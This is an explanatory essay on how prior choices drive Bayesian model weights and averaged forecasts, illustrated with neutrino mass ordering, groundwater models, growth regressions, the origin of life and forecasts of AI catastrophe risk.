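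Maurice Bartlett found this effect while correcting a slip in Lindley's paper, which had spread the alternative's prior evenly over an interval but left the interval's width out of the formula. With the width included, an even prior over the entire number line makes the null certain whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". According to Wagenmakers and Ly, Harold Jeffreys had published both results more than two decades earlier. In 1935 Jeffreys wrote that if the range of possible values has no limit, no number of observations could establish a difference.

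The two names have been confused ever since. Robert (1993), in *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, uses "Jeffreys-Lindley paradox" for the effect of widening the prior, as do many later papers. The distinction matters because a remedy for one paradox often does nothing for the other. Someone who never uses p-values can largely ignore Lindley's paradox, which concerns a disagreement between p-values and Bayes factors. Bartlett's paradox is more serious for Bayesian model averaging, because widening a prior can change the averaged prediction when nothing else has changed.

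### Why the estimate stays put while the weight collapses

The estimate of μ under the alternative is almost the same in all three rows of the table. To estimate μ, the analyst multiplies the likelihood of the data at each value of μ by the prior density there, then rescales the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only values of μ near 0.25 fit the data, and a wide bell-curve prior is almost flat over that short range. Making the prior ten times as wide makes it about a tenth as high throughout the range, and the rescaling cancels that factor of ten.

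No such rescaling takes place in the marginal likelihood. For a large sample, LaMont and Wiggins write it as

$$p(y \mid M) \approx \frac{V_N}{V_0} \times p(y \mid \hat{\theta}, M)$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the best-fitting parameter value, V₀ is the volume of parameter values the prior covers, and V_N is the volume consistent with the data. The ratio V_N/V₀ is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor. It is roughly the chance that a value drawn at random from the prior would fit the data. If the prior is ten times as wide, V₀ is ten times as large and the marginal likelihood a tenth as large.

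Each parameter with a vague prior multiplies the penalty. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) shows that if a model has d parameters and their priors all have a large scale c, its marginal likelihood is proportional to c⁻ᵈ. Making the priors on three parameters ten times as wide therefore cuts the model's Bayes factor about a thousandfold. If rival models share the same vague scale, the one with the fewest parameters gains most.

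The usual check, which is to try a few wide priors and see whether each model's estimates change, doesn't reveal this effect. The estimates hardly change, so an analyst may conclude that the choice of prior is harmless. That is true of each model taken alone but not of the average, which also depends on the models' weights. In the table, the averaged estimate of the displacement falls from 0.170 to 0.006, almost entirely because the weights change.

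The Bayes factor for the null stays about ten times higher with τ = 10 than with τ = 1, however large the sample. If the bead has moved, the evidence eventually becomes so strong that a factor of ten no longer matters. But when there are few data or the models make similar predictions, as with rival accounts of a rare catastrophe, a factor of ten can easily outweigh all the evidence.

*Dynamic or Systematic?* (2025) examines whether recent signs that dark energy is changing might instead come from a small error in the measured brightness of nearby supernovae. Its prior on that error is uniform from −0.1 to 0.1 magnitudes, and the data confine the error well within this range. Widening the range to −1 to 1 would spread the prior over ten times the range, so the marginal likelihood of the model with the error would be about a tenth as large and its natural logarithm would fall by 2.3. The paper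 defends the narrow range on the grounds that the astronomers who made the measurements would probably have noticed a larger error. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about the astronomers rather than on the supernova data.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use patients from earlier trials to supplement the control group of a new one. They often combine an informative prior, based on the old patients, with a vague one meant to take over if the new patients differ. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that if the weights on the two priors stay fixed while the vague one is made ever wider, the analysis ends up relying completely on the old patients, even when the new ones plainly contradict them.

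### A case from cosmology

Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, examine a case where nobody has a firm basis for choosing a prior. Cosmologists want to know the tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, which compares the strength of gravitational waves from the very early universe with that of the density variations that later grew into galaxies. One possible prior spreads the probability evenly over values of r between 0 and 1. Another spreads it evenly over the logarithm of r, so that each power of ten gets the same share.

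With a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of r from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, the log marginal likelihood was about −1432.4. Raising the lower limit to 10⁻⁵ gave −1433.0, a difference within numerical error. Spreading the prior evenly over r itself gave −1435.4, which is about 3 lower than the first result and reduces the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 20. If the model and a rival had each had a weight of 0.5 under the first prior, this change to the prior on one parameter would have lowered the model's weight to about 0.05.

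This differs from the bead example in two ways. First, the estimate of r changed along with the weight, because the data give only an upper limit on r and the shape of the prior still matters below it. Second, the prior that spans ten powers of ten did slightly better than the one that spans five, so a wider range does not always lower a model's weight. The weight falls when the prior puts more probability on values that fit the data badly. The even spread over r puts 90% of its probability above 0.1, whereas the even spread over the logarithm from 10⁻¹⁰ puts only 10% there, though each looks neutral on its own scale. Cosmologists have had a similar dispute over neutrino masses.

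### Ten quiet years

The problem also affects models of rare events such as catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has not happened in the ten years since it first became possible. One model says it cannot happen, so its yearly hazard is zero. The other assumes the same unknown hazard h every year, with a prior that spreads h evenly between 0 and some maximum c. Each model has a prior weight of 0.5.

Putting half the weight on an exact value such as zero allows evidence to make that value probable. An even spread over all possible proportions gives any exact proportion a probability of zero, so a law such as "all ravens are black" could never become probable, however many black ravens turned up. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea of giving a general law its own prior probability.

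Under the nil model, ten quiet years had a probability of 1. Under the other model their probability is the average of (1 − h)¹⁰ over the prior:

$$\frac{1}{c}\int_0^c (1-h)^{10}\,dh = \frac{1-(1-c)^{11}}{11c}$$

The Bayes factor for the nil model is 1 divided by this figure. The results for three values of c are:

| Maximum hazard c | Averaged hazard before the data | Bayes factor for nil | Posterior weight of nil | Hazard next year if not nil | Averaged hazard next year |
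|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 0.92 | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 0.62 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.49% | 0.24% |

The analyst with c = 1 began with by far the highest forecast but ends with a lower one than the analyst with c = 0.1. Ten quiet years almost rule out yearly hazards above about 40%, and with c = 1 most of the prior probability lies in that region. The low hazards in the same model fit the record well, but they lose weight too because the averaging gives the whole model a single weight. An analyst who had listed "hazard below 10%" and "hazard above 10%" as separate models would have seen the second lose most of its weight while the first kept a substantial share.

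With c = 0.01, the quiet years barely change the averaged hazard, which starts at 0.25% and ends at 0.24%. Nearly all of it comes from the choice of c and the equal prior weights. The final forecasts in the table differ almost sevenfold, though all three analysts saw the same record and gave the nil model the same prior weight.

The nil model itself has a large effect. With c = 1 and no nil model, the forecast after n quiet years is 1/(n + 2) (Laplace's rule of succession), or 1 in 12 after ten years. Adding a nil model with a prior weight of 0.5 lowers the forecast to 1/(n + 2)², or 1 in 144 after ten years. Someone who averages "AI cannot cause a catastrophe" with "AI may cause one, at some completely unknown rate" will therefore get a reassuringly low forecast from a short uneventful record, mostly because the second model is so vague.

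### Remedies and the choices they leave open

The most direct remedy is to replace the vague prior with one that describes what the analyst considers plausible. *The Importance of Prior Choice in Model Selection* (Lawrence, Gramacy and colleagues, 2018) did this for ten species of North American duck. The study examined whether a large population in one year holds back growth in later years, and over how many years (from zero to five) the effect extends. The counts covered only about fifty years, and simulations showed that a record that short could only weakly favour the right model.

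The usual independent bell-curve priors favoured the models with fewer years. Many parameter values implied populations that explode or fluctuate wildly, unlike real duck populations. With a prior variance of 1, 48% of the prior probability fell on plausible behaviour in the one-year model, but only 31% in the five-year model. Lawrence and colleagues rebuilt the priors so that each model with a delayed effect had the same overall spread, and centred them on populations that settle at a stable level. In their simulations, this removed most of the advantage for simple models. None of the final weights on the real data were conclusive, which seems right for such a weak record.

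This approach needs knowledge of the subject. Biologists know roughly how duck populations behave, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how often advanced AI systems cause catastrophes. Most of the other remedies are meant to work without such knowledge.

A *unit-information prior* carries as much information as a single observation. In the bead example this means τ = 1, which gives the null a weight of 0.31. This rules out arbitrarily wide priors, but the analyst has to decide what counts as one observation. LaMont and Wiggins point out that averaging the measurements in pairs halves the number of observations but leaves the estimate and its standard error unchanged. The unit-information prior narrows, and the null's weight falls to 0.25. With batches of ten, it falls to 0.16. For a record of AI accidents, the unit might be a year, a new model or a single use, and these would give very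 different priors.

Dellaportas and colleagues also object that a prior narrow enough to give sensible weights may pull a model's estimates closer to the prior's centre than the analyst wants. A unit-information prior also does not remove Lindley's paradox, since the figure of 16,816 observations already assumes one. Bartlett proposed narrowing the prior as the planned sample grows, reasoning that people who collect a lot of data expect a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that people collect large samples for many other reasons, including having the money, and that under this rule no amount of data could strongly support the null. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs a prior that expresses complete indifference to the sample size, which makes the Bayes factor independent of n, but claims only to partly relieve the paradox.

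*Intrinsic* and *fractional* Bayes factors use part of the data to turn a vague prior into a usable one. The intrinsic version trains the prior on small subsets of the observations and compares the models on the rest. The fractional version uses a fraction b of the information in the whole data set for training. For the bead, with a completely flat prior on μ, the fractional Bayes factor is

$$BF_{01} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{b}}\,\exp\left\{-\frac{z^2}{2}(1-b)\right\}$$

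This is the original formula with 1/b in place of 1 + nτ², so choosing b sets the width of the prior. With b = 0.01 the null's weight is 0.31, and with b = 0.1 it is 0.16. LaMont and Wiggins find the same kind of dependence when they vary the split between training and comparison data. By their large-sample formula, a displacement must be about 1.5 standard errors to favour the alternative if half the data go to training, and about 2.4 if 1% do.

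Training also uses up data, which is a serious problem when there are few. In the quiet-years example with c = 1, training the prior on the first year and comparing the models on the other nine lowers the Bayes factor for nil from 11 to 5.5. Training the prior on the first five years lowers the factor to 1.8, and nothing in the record indicates which split is right.

Another approach keeps the vague prior but raises the model's prior weight to compensate. Dellaportas and colleagues set

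$$p(M) \propto p_0(M)\, c^{\,d}$$

where p₀ is a baseline weight, c is the scale of the within-model prior relative to a unit-information prior, and d is the number of parameters. The factor cᵈ cancels the c⁻ᵈ in the marginal likelihood. In the bead example with equal baselines, the null's posterior weight stays at about 0.31 for all three prior scales.

The analyst still has to choose the baselines. Robert's 1993 rule sets the prior odds on the null equal to the height of the alternative's prior at zero. This also cancels the effect of width, but the null's weight settles at about 0.15, half the other figure. Robert later called the rule flawed because a distribution doesn't fix the height of its density at any point. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox* (2015) concludes that no rule linking the null's prior weight to the width of the alternative's prior works if that width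 is infinite.

Compensating in this way is also awkward to interpret. At τ = 100, Dellaportas and colleagues' rule gives the alternative a prior weight of 0.99, so an analyst who has no idea how far the bead moved has to be almost certain that it moved. The rule also assumes that the data narrow the parameter to values well inside the prior's range, which ten quiet years don't do. If prior odds of 1 to 1 are right for c = 1, scaling them by width gives the nil model posterior weights of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.99 as c falls from 1 to 0.01. The last figure would be near-certainty, although the Bayes factor is only 1.05.

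Some statisticians blame Lindley's paradox on the point null, the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero. In a paper on the nature of the paradox, Lovric argues that the only genuine resolution is to test whether the effect lies in a small interval around zero. People who use p-values would then run an equivalence test, which asks whether the effect is too small to matter, and in a large enough sample they would reach the same answer as Bayesians. The width of the interval is also a judgement, but at least it has a practical meaning.

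Widening the null from a point to an interval does not cure Bartlett's paradox. Suppose the null spreads its prior evenly over displacements from −0.1 to 0.1, and the alternative covers everything outside. As τ rises from 1 to 10 to 100, the null's posterior weight in the bead example rises from 0.46 to 0.90 to 0.99. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) reports the same pattern for an average of exactly zero, with the probability of a small interval rising from 0.50 to 0.999 as the prior becomes a thousand times as wide. In the quiet-years example, replacing "the hazard is nil" with "the hazard is at most one in a thousand a year" barely changes the result, and with c = 1 the Bayes factor is still about 11.

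The remaining option is to report how the answer depends on the prior. This used to take a lot of computation because each new prior meant fitting the model again. Hu and McEwen reuse the calculations from the first fit, which reduced the work for one alternative prior in the cosmology case from over 1,000 processor-hours to less than one. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) obtains a model's marginal likelihood across a range of prior settings from a single extended fit, and also applies the method to Bayesian model averaging.

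The usefulness of a sensitivity report depends on the range of priors it covers. For a trial with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, Lovric finds that the Bayes factor for the null rises from 0.62 to 20.7, a 33-fold difference, as the prior width τ goes from 0.05 to 2. Lovric considers every prior in that range defensible, but someone who knew that effects in the field are always small would exclude most of the upper end. Reporting the width at which the favored model changes avoids fixing the range in advance, since readers can decide whether their own prior would be narrower or wider.

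For the quiet-years example, such a report would give next year's averaged hazard as 0.7%, 1.6% or 0.24%, depending on whether the maximum yearly hazard is set at 1, 0.1 or 0.01, with equal prior weights throughout. This is less convenient than a single number, but it lets a reader who thinks a yearly hazard above 10% was never plausible set aside the first figure and the apparently strong evidence for safety that came with it.

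## What has happened in sciences with too little data?

Physicists have argued since 2017 about whether the preference for one of two models of neutrino masses comes from the data or from the modellers' priors. The limits on the masses tightened a great deal during the argument, and both sides published enough detail to show how much of each answer came from the data. Hydrologists, economists and astrobiologists have faced the same problem, but their data improved much less.

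### Three masses in two possible orders

Neutrinos are extremely light particles with three different masses. Physicists can't measure these masses directly, but they can calculate the differences between the squares of the masses by observing how neutrinos change type as they travel. One difference is about 0.000075 and the other about 0.0025, in squared electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Two of the masses are therefore close together. The third is larger than both in the *normal* ordering and smaller than both in the *inverted* ordering.

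Each ordering has a minimum total mass. If the lightest neutrino weighs nothing, the normal ordering gives masses of 0, √0.000075 ≈ 0.009 and √0.0025 = 0.050 eV, which add up to 0.059 eV. The inverted ordering needs two masses near 0.050 eV, so its total is at least 0.099 eV. Cosmologists can put an upper limit on the total because heavier neutrinos would have changed how the universe expanded and how matter clumped together.

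*Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy* (Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues, 2017) gave the two orderings equal prior weights and used an upper limit of 0.13 eV on the sum of the neutrino masses. It reported odds of 42:1 for the normal ordering, a posterior weight of about 98%, though that limit comfortably allowed both orderings.

Their within-model prior treated the three masses as draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an unknown centre and width. A simpler prior, which spreads each mass evenly on a logarithmic scale, shows why this favours the normal ordering. Let m₁ and m₂ be the lighter and heavier masses in the close pair, and m₃ the remaining mass. For any given m₁ and m₃, the measured difference within the pair confines m₂ to a narrow band. In the normal ordering, m₂ can be as small as 0.009 eV, and the band's width is about 2.2% of that value. In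 the inverted ordering, m₂ is at least 0.05 eV, and the band's width is only about 0.06% of that value. At these minimum values, a mass drawn from the logarithmic prior is about 32 times as likely to land in the band under the normal ordering.

If the small difference had been exactly zero, this factor would drop out, and Simpson and colleagues calculate that a limit of 0.12 eV would then give odds of only 1.8:1. But the small difference has almost no effect on anything cosmologists observe. It changes the odds because of what the prior implies about close pairs.

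In the full analysis, with the centre and width unknown, the oscillation data alone gave odds of only 2.6:1. Narrow bell curves make three nearly equal masses likely, which fits both orderings. The cosmological limit then excluded most of those cases, and the odds rose to 7:1 with a limit of 0.5 eV, 18:1 with 0.2 eV and 42:1 with 0.13 eV. The cosmological data were necessary for the result, but they raised the odds largely by excluding the part of the prior in which the inverted ordering was plausible.

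### The reply, and what counts as neutral

Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, objected that the prior had produced the result. Analyses with priors that favoured neither ordering before the cosmological data had found odds of about 2:1 to 3:1 for the normal ordering. They estimated that the data behind the 3:1 figure would have given 90:1 or more under the prior they criticised. With equal prior weights on the two orderings, changing only the within-model prior would therefore reduce the posterior weight of the inverted ordering from 25% to about 1%.

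Simpson and colleagues answered the charge of bias by pointing out that their prior treats the three neutrino masses alike. Before any oscillation data, the third mass is therefore as likely to be the lightest as the heaviest.

Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, tested neutrality differently, by drawing sets of three masses from a prior. They counted a set as normal if the squares of the two lighter masses were closer together than the squares of the two heavier ones, and as inverted otherwise. When the prior was a very narrow bell curve in the logarithm of mass, the two orderings came up equally often. With wider curves, normal sets outnumbered inverted ones by 3 to 1 and then by 16 to 1. For example, if the masses are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 eV, the squares of the first two differ by about 0.0001 and those of the last two by about 0.01, so the set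 is normal. Almost any three masses spread over several powers of ten give the same result.

Both descriptions of the 2017 prior are correct. Simpson and colleagues label the masses first, so the discovery that masses 1 and 2 form the close pair counts as evidence for the normal ordering. Their critics define the labels by the close pair, so the same preference is already in the prior. The posterior odds are the same either way, and the dispute is over whether to call part of them evidence. Someone should accept the preference if they think the logarithmic prior describes how nature produces masses, but not if they know only that there is a close pair and have no opinion about whether it is light or heavy.

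The group behind the 2017 paper, with one new member, reported in 2022 that the odds for the normal ordering were above 140:1 under every prior they tried. Gariazzo and colleagues, six of whom had signed the 2017 reply, responded by comparing five ways of setting up the priors. Some put priors on the three neutrino masses, and others on the two differences between squared masses and either the lightest mass or the total. With an upper limit of 0.09 eV on the total, the Bayes factor for the normal ordering ranged from just over 5 to about 175, a 33-fold spread.

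These figures leave out the oscillation experiments' own results, which at the time separately favored the normal ordering by a factor of about 25 to 33. Including that factor gives odds of roughly 130:1 to 175:1 even under the most neutral prior, close to the figure that the other group had called decisive. Gariazzo and colleagues described the same strength of evidence as 2.7 standard deviations (2.7σ), which particle physicists don't regard as conclusive, so by then part of the disagreement was about how much evidence a discovery needs. But Gariazzo and colleagues also showed that most of the support came from the oscillation experiments, and that the cosmological limit had added only 0.6σ.

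### Why a tighter mass limit made a difference

The four researchers who wrote the 2017 paper returned to the question in *From Evidence to Evident* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026). They used a limit of 0.064 eV, from the galaxy survey DESI and the Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, which is below the inverted ordering's minimum of 0.099 eV. They tried four within-model priors, which spread the masses over either a linear or a logarithmic scale and either did or did not draw them from a common distribution. All four Bayes factors favoured the normal ordering, at about 510, 2,300, 11,000 and 11,000.

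The total mass could separate the orderings because the inverted total cannot be below 0.099 eV. Under a limit of 0.5 eV, both orderings allow masses that fit almost perfectly, and the odds depend mainly on how much prior probability those masses have under each ordering. Under a limit of 0.064 eV, even the best-fitting inverted masses fit poorly.

We can separate the two effects by comparing the fit at the two minimum totals, which requires no prior on the masses. The calculation below uses a bell curve centred on zero for the older limits. For the newest limit, it uses the curve that Jimenez and colleagues fitted to the data. All the odds leave out the evidence from oscillation experiments that favours one ordering.

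| Year | Limit on total mass | Ratio of fits at the two minimum totals | Odds under a more neutral prior | Odds under the 2017 prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.13 eV | 2.1 | 2:1 to 3:1 | 42:1 |
| 2022 | 0.09 eV | 4.8 | just over 5:1 | about 175:1 |
| 2026 | 0.064 eV | 12 | about 24:1 | about 530:1 |

The odds under the more neutral priors stay fairly close to the ratio of fits, so they mostly reflect the data. The 2017 prior multiplies those odds by 14 to 33 in every row, with no sign of the factor shrinking. Jimenez and colleagues describe their result as dominated by the likelihood, which is fair for the more neutral prior. Under the 2017 prior, however, the choice of prior still contributes more than the cosmological fit does.

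The posterior weights nevertheless depend much less on the prior than they used to. With the oscillation evidence included, the two priors give odds of 510:1 and 11,000:1, or weights of 99.8% and 99.99%. The odds still differ by a factor of about 20, but this no longer matters in practice to anyone who starts from equal prior weights.

Jimenez and colleagues appear to have made one error in their published totals. They include a factor of about 21 for the oscillation experiments, but the difference in fit they quote (Δχ² of 9.4) would give about 110. Correcting this would make their case about five times stronger.

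They also suggest using the data to choose between priors, by giving the 2017 prior and the more neutral one equal weights and updating them. The resulting odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favor of the 2017 prior. But doubling the largest mass that the priors allow, from 0.5 to 1 eV, raises these odds about 30-fold, because the linear prior then puts far more of its probability on masses that the data exclude. This is Bartlett's paradox again, now in a comparison of priors. The result is of little help in judging which prior is more reasonable, since almost nobody thought masses near 1 eV were likely beforehand.

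### What the mass limit assumes

Jimenez and colleagues say that they take the mass limit at face value. The limit depends on a model of the universe, and the standard one assumes a constant density of dark energy. When they let it vary, they still find odds above 40:1 under the more neutral prior and around 100:1 or more under the 2017 prior. But their fitted curve for this case is only about twice as high at 0.059 eV as at 0.099 eV, so most of the 40 comes from the factor of 21 from the oscillation experiments.

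*Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), a separate analysis, supports this reading. It computes the Bayes factor for the normal ordering from cosmological data alone, with a prior spread evenly over the lightest mass. The factor is about 27 in the standard cosmological model, close to the 24 in the table. It falls to about 2.7 if dark energy can change, and to between 1.5 and 1.6 if the curvature of space and several other quantities can vary too. The cosmological evidence is therefore strong only for someone who puts most of their weight on the standard model.

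Under the standard model, the normal ordering also fits the data badly. In the same analysis, 94% of the posterior probability for the total mass lies below 0.059 eV, which neither ordering allows. The normal ordering is favored because it fits less badly than the inverted ordering, as in the invented example where an accident had a probability of 0.006 under one model and 0.002 under the other. A later DESI analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), puts the 95% upper limit at 0.0592 eV, almost exactly the normal ordering's minimum. If dark energy can change, the limit rises to 0.166 eV, well above the minimum for either ordering.

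Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?* (2026) takes limits below 0.059 eV as a sign that some underlying assumption has failed. In *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2026), Ivanov, Philcox and their co-authors are more confident in the normal ordering. In the standard model, they find a limit of 0.049 eV and disfavour the inverted ordering at about 3.5σ. With changing dark energy, the limit is 0.077 eV and the significance falls to about 2.4σ. The 2.4σ result is more persuasive because it does not rely on the mismatch between data sets that sharpens the standard limit. It is also much weaker evidence than odds in the thousands suggest.

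Oscillation experiments can test the ordering without relying on cosmology, but their result is so far fragile. Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, compared measurements from nuclear reactors with measurements of another type of neutrino, mostly from accelerators, and found that together they disfavour the inverted ordering at 1.9σ. But the two most precise accelerator experiments, T2K and NOvA, point to opposite orderings. Their estimates of the larger difference in squared mass disagree by about 3.5%, which is compatible with chance but comparable to the effect that distinguishes the orderings. Combining just these two with the reactor data disfavoured the inverted ordering at 1.1σ, but moving NOvA's estimate to T2K's value disfavoured the normal ordering at 1.7σ. The global fit that Jimenez and colleagues use also draws on other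 measurements, so its preference doesn't rest on this comparison alone.

In this dispute, the choice of prior changed the forecasts as much as the weights. If neutrinos are their own antiparticles, a rare form of radioactive decay should occur at a rate set by an "effective mass". Jimenez and colleagues calculate a 95% range for this mass of 1 to 12 thousandths of an eV under the normal ordering, and 18 to 50 under the inverted one. Because the ranges don't overlap, the chance of a value in the higher range is roughly the posterior weight of the inverted ordering. That chance is 25% if the odds favour the normal ordering by 3:1, about 2% at 42:1 and 0.2% at 510:1. In 2017, a laboratory deciding how large a detector to build would have planned differently depending on which group's prior it believed.

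### Prior weights in groundwater and rock

The physicists gave both orderings equal prior weights throughout, so the within-model priors accounted for the differences. Hydrologists have also studied what happens when the prior weights themselves change. If an analyst moves an amount of posterior weight δ from model A to model B, the averaged forecast changes by

$$\delta \times (\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

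where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' forecasts. Large changes in the weights are therefore harmless when the models agree about the quantity of interest.

Ye, Neuman and colleagues (2005), in *Sensitivity analysis and assessment of prior model probabilities in MLBMA with application to unsaturated fractured tuff*, studied how easily air passes through fractured volcanic rock in Arizona. They had borehole measurements and seven models of how this permeability varies from place to place. Their method relies mainly on each model's best-fitting parameters, so a vague prior over those parameters is less able to distort the models' weights. They compared equal prior weights with weights based on analysts' views of which models were more plausible.

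The best set of informed prior weights left less uncertainty about which model was right and predicted permeability better than equal weights did, which is evidence that prior weights can carry information. But the researchers used the data to choose among several sets of opinions, so the improvement does not show that any one analyst's opinions would have helped.

Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues (2009) varied the prior weights much more widely in *Sensitivity analysis of prior model probabilities and the value of prior knowledge in the assessment of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater modelling*. They invented a three-dimensional groundwater system, described it with seven alternative models, and tested a large grid of possible prior weights. The posterior weights were very sensitive to the prior weights, and so were the averaged forecasts and their estimated uncertainty.

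Adding suitable knowledge about which models were more plausible reduced the variance of the averaged forecasts by up to 60% compared with equal weights. But the share of the variance that came from differences between models hardly fell, and the researchers concluded that reducing it further would take more data. A smaller variance is an improvement only if the added knowledge is correct, because an analyst who confidently favoured the wrong model could get an equally narrow forecast.

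### Which of 67 causes explain economic growth?

Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have few countries and many candidate explanations, such as schooling, trade, religion and geography. *On the effect of prior assumptions in Bayesian model averaging with applications to growth regression* (Ley and Steel, 2009) uses three data sets, each with 41 to 67 candidate explanations and 72 to 93 countries. Each model is a regression on a subset of the candidates. With 67 candidates there are 2⁶⁷ models, or about 10²⁰, so nobody can set the prior weights one at a time.

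A common shortcut is to give every candidate the same probability θ of being in the model, independently of the others. Setting θ to one half gives all models equal prior weights, but with 67 candidates it also means being about 95% sure that between 25 and 42 of them belong in the model. An economist who expects around seven causes would set θ to 7/67 instead.

Each extra variable multiplies a model's prior odds by θ/(1 − θ), which is 1 in the first case and about 0.12 in the second. If one model has five more variables than another, the two economists' prior odds differ by a factor of about 46,000. Data from fewer than a hundred countries often can't outweigh a difference that large.

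Ley and Steel compared this approach with treating θ as unknown and giving it a prior. The analyst still states an expected number of causes but commits to it much less strongly. Changing that number from 7 to 33.5 then changes the prior odds between a ten-variable model and a five-variable one by a factor of only about 1.8. They found that this kind of prior made the posterior results much less sensitive to the expected number, and they recommended it.

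Within-model priors mattered too. Ley and Steel considered two standard widths for the prior on the regression coefficients, one based on the number of countries and the other on the number of candidate variables. Ignoring differences in fit, the wider prior divides a model's marginal likelihood by about 67 for each extra variable, and the narrower one by about 9, in a data set with 88 countries and 67 candidates. For five extra variables, the two penalties differ by a factor of about 18,000. The prior on coefficients and the prior on models therefore both have large effects, and an analyst can offset one with the other without noticing.

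Forecasts can change less than these weights do. If two candidate causes are strongly correlated across countries, a model with one may forecast almost the same growth as a model with the other, so shifting weight between them hardly changes the averaged forecast. But the weights still matter to a government deciding which of the two causes to change, as the direction of causation did in the job training example.

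### How readily does life arise?

Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable. Many people have taken this as a sign that life arises easily wherever conditions are right. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2012) examines how strong this evidence is when it comes from only one planet.

Their model assumes that life arises at random at an unknown constant rate λ per billion years. It also takes account of the fact that intelligent observers need time to evolve, so anyone asking the question must live on a planet where life began early enough. Let a be the time from habitability to the first life, and b the longest delay that would still have left time for observers to evolve by now. The probability of life starting within time a, given that it started within time b, is

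$$L(\lambda) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda a}}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}}$$

This is close to 1 when λ is very large and levels off at a/b, rather than zero, when λ is very small, because any planet with observers is one where life began early enough for them to evolve, however low the rate. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the Bayes factor for any high rate over any low one is at most 15. In their more conservative cases, it is barely above 1.

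The rest depends on the prior for λ. The table shows the probability that λ is below 1, meaning an average wait of more than a billion years, under three priors that might each seem neutral. The probabilities come from applying the formula to the optimistic case, with λ between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years.

| Prior spread evenly over | Probability of a slow rate before the data | Probability after the data |
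|---|---|---|
| The rate λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| The logarithm of λ | 50% | 9% |
| The average waiting time, 1/λ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The evidence favours a fast rate in every row, but the conclusions range from near-certainty that life arises quickly to near-certainty that it doesn't. The middle row is not a safe compromise, because its result depends on the lowest rate the analyst allows. Lowering that limit to 10⁻¹¹ per billion years raises the final probability of a slow rate from 9% to 24%. The analysis uses only one model, so the differences in its conclusions come from the prior within that model, and forecasts for other planets change with that prior.

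Spiegel and Turner point out that finding a single case of life that arose independently, such as on Mars, would be much stronger evidence. Life can begin on a planet without observers, so the denominator drops out of the formula. The probability of finding such life then keeps falling towards zero as λ does. Very low rates would therefore lose most of their weight under any of the three priors, unless the analyst had initially given them nearly all the probability.

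## Can weights be set without the modeller's judgement?

Statisticians have proposed several rules that set the weights automatically, so that an analyst doesn't have to defend a personal opinion about which model is right. There is a sensible argument for each rule, but every one requires some choice that the data don't settle, such as what counts as a separate model. For AI catastrophe, that choice can change the estimate as much as picking the weights by hand.

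### Equal weights and the counting of models

The simplest rule gives every model on the list the same weight. If the analyst has no reason to prefer Low to High, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 seem to favour neither. Suppose a colleague then splits High into three variants, in which the catastrophe starts with a laboratory accident, a cyberattack or a war. All three put the risk at 20%. The list now has four models, so High's share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the averaged risk from 10.5% to 15.25%. The accident in the first example, which was three times as likely under High as under Low, raised the estimate by the same amount, but here nobody has learned anything about AI. If the colleague had split Low into three variants instead, the averaged risk would have fallen to 5.75%.

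This matters more because lists of models don't grow at random. People who worry about a danger probably write more detailed accounts of it than people who don't, so equal weights on published models partly reflect who has been writing.

*Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) shows how severe the problem can be. If nine of ten candidate causes are nearly identical and the first is unrelated to them, there are 1,024 possible regressions but only four distinct explanations: neither the first cause nor the group of nine matters, only the first matters, only the group matters, or both matter. A reasonable analyst might give each explanation a weight of 1/4. Equal weights on the regressions instead give "only the first matters" a weight of 1/1,024 and make "only the group matters" 511 times as probable.

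Adding copies of a model can also make predictions worse. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and averaged eight models, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. They then added more and more copies of the model centred on 4. With 15 observations, the copies gained weight and the averaged predictions got worse.

### Sharing weight among similar models

George's remedy is a *dilution prior*, which spreads weight evenly over groups of similar models and then divides each group's share among its members. One version makes a model's prior weight proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others:

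$$p(M_k) \propto \sum_{j} D(M_k, M_j)$$

Three equally distant models each get a weight of 1/3. If the third model instead coincides with the second, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the example with four models, suppose the distance is 1 between Low and each High variant, and 0 between the variants. The distances then sum to 3 for Low and 1 for each variant, so Low's weight returns to 1/2 and the averaged risk to 10.5%.

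The rule works less well with more than two groups. Suppose there are three equally distant accounts of AI risk and somebody writes one of them up in ten versions. That account's total share rises from 0.33 to 0.48, which is still better than the 0.83 it would get under equal weights. George presents the method as an outline and expects that statisticians will need better methods.

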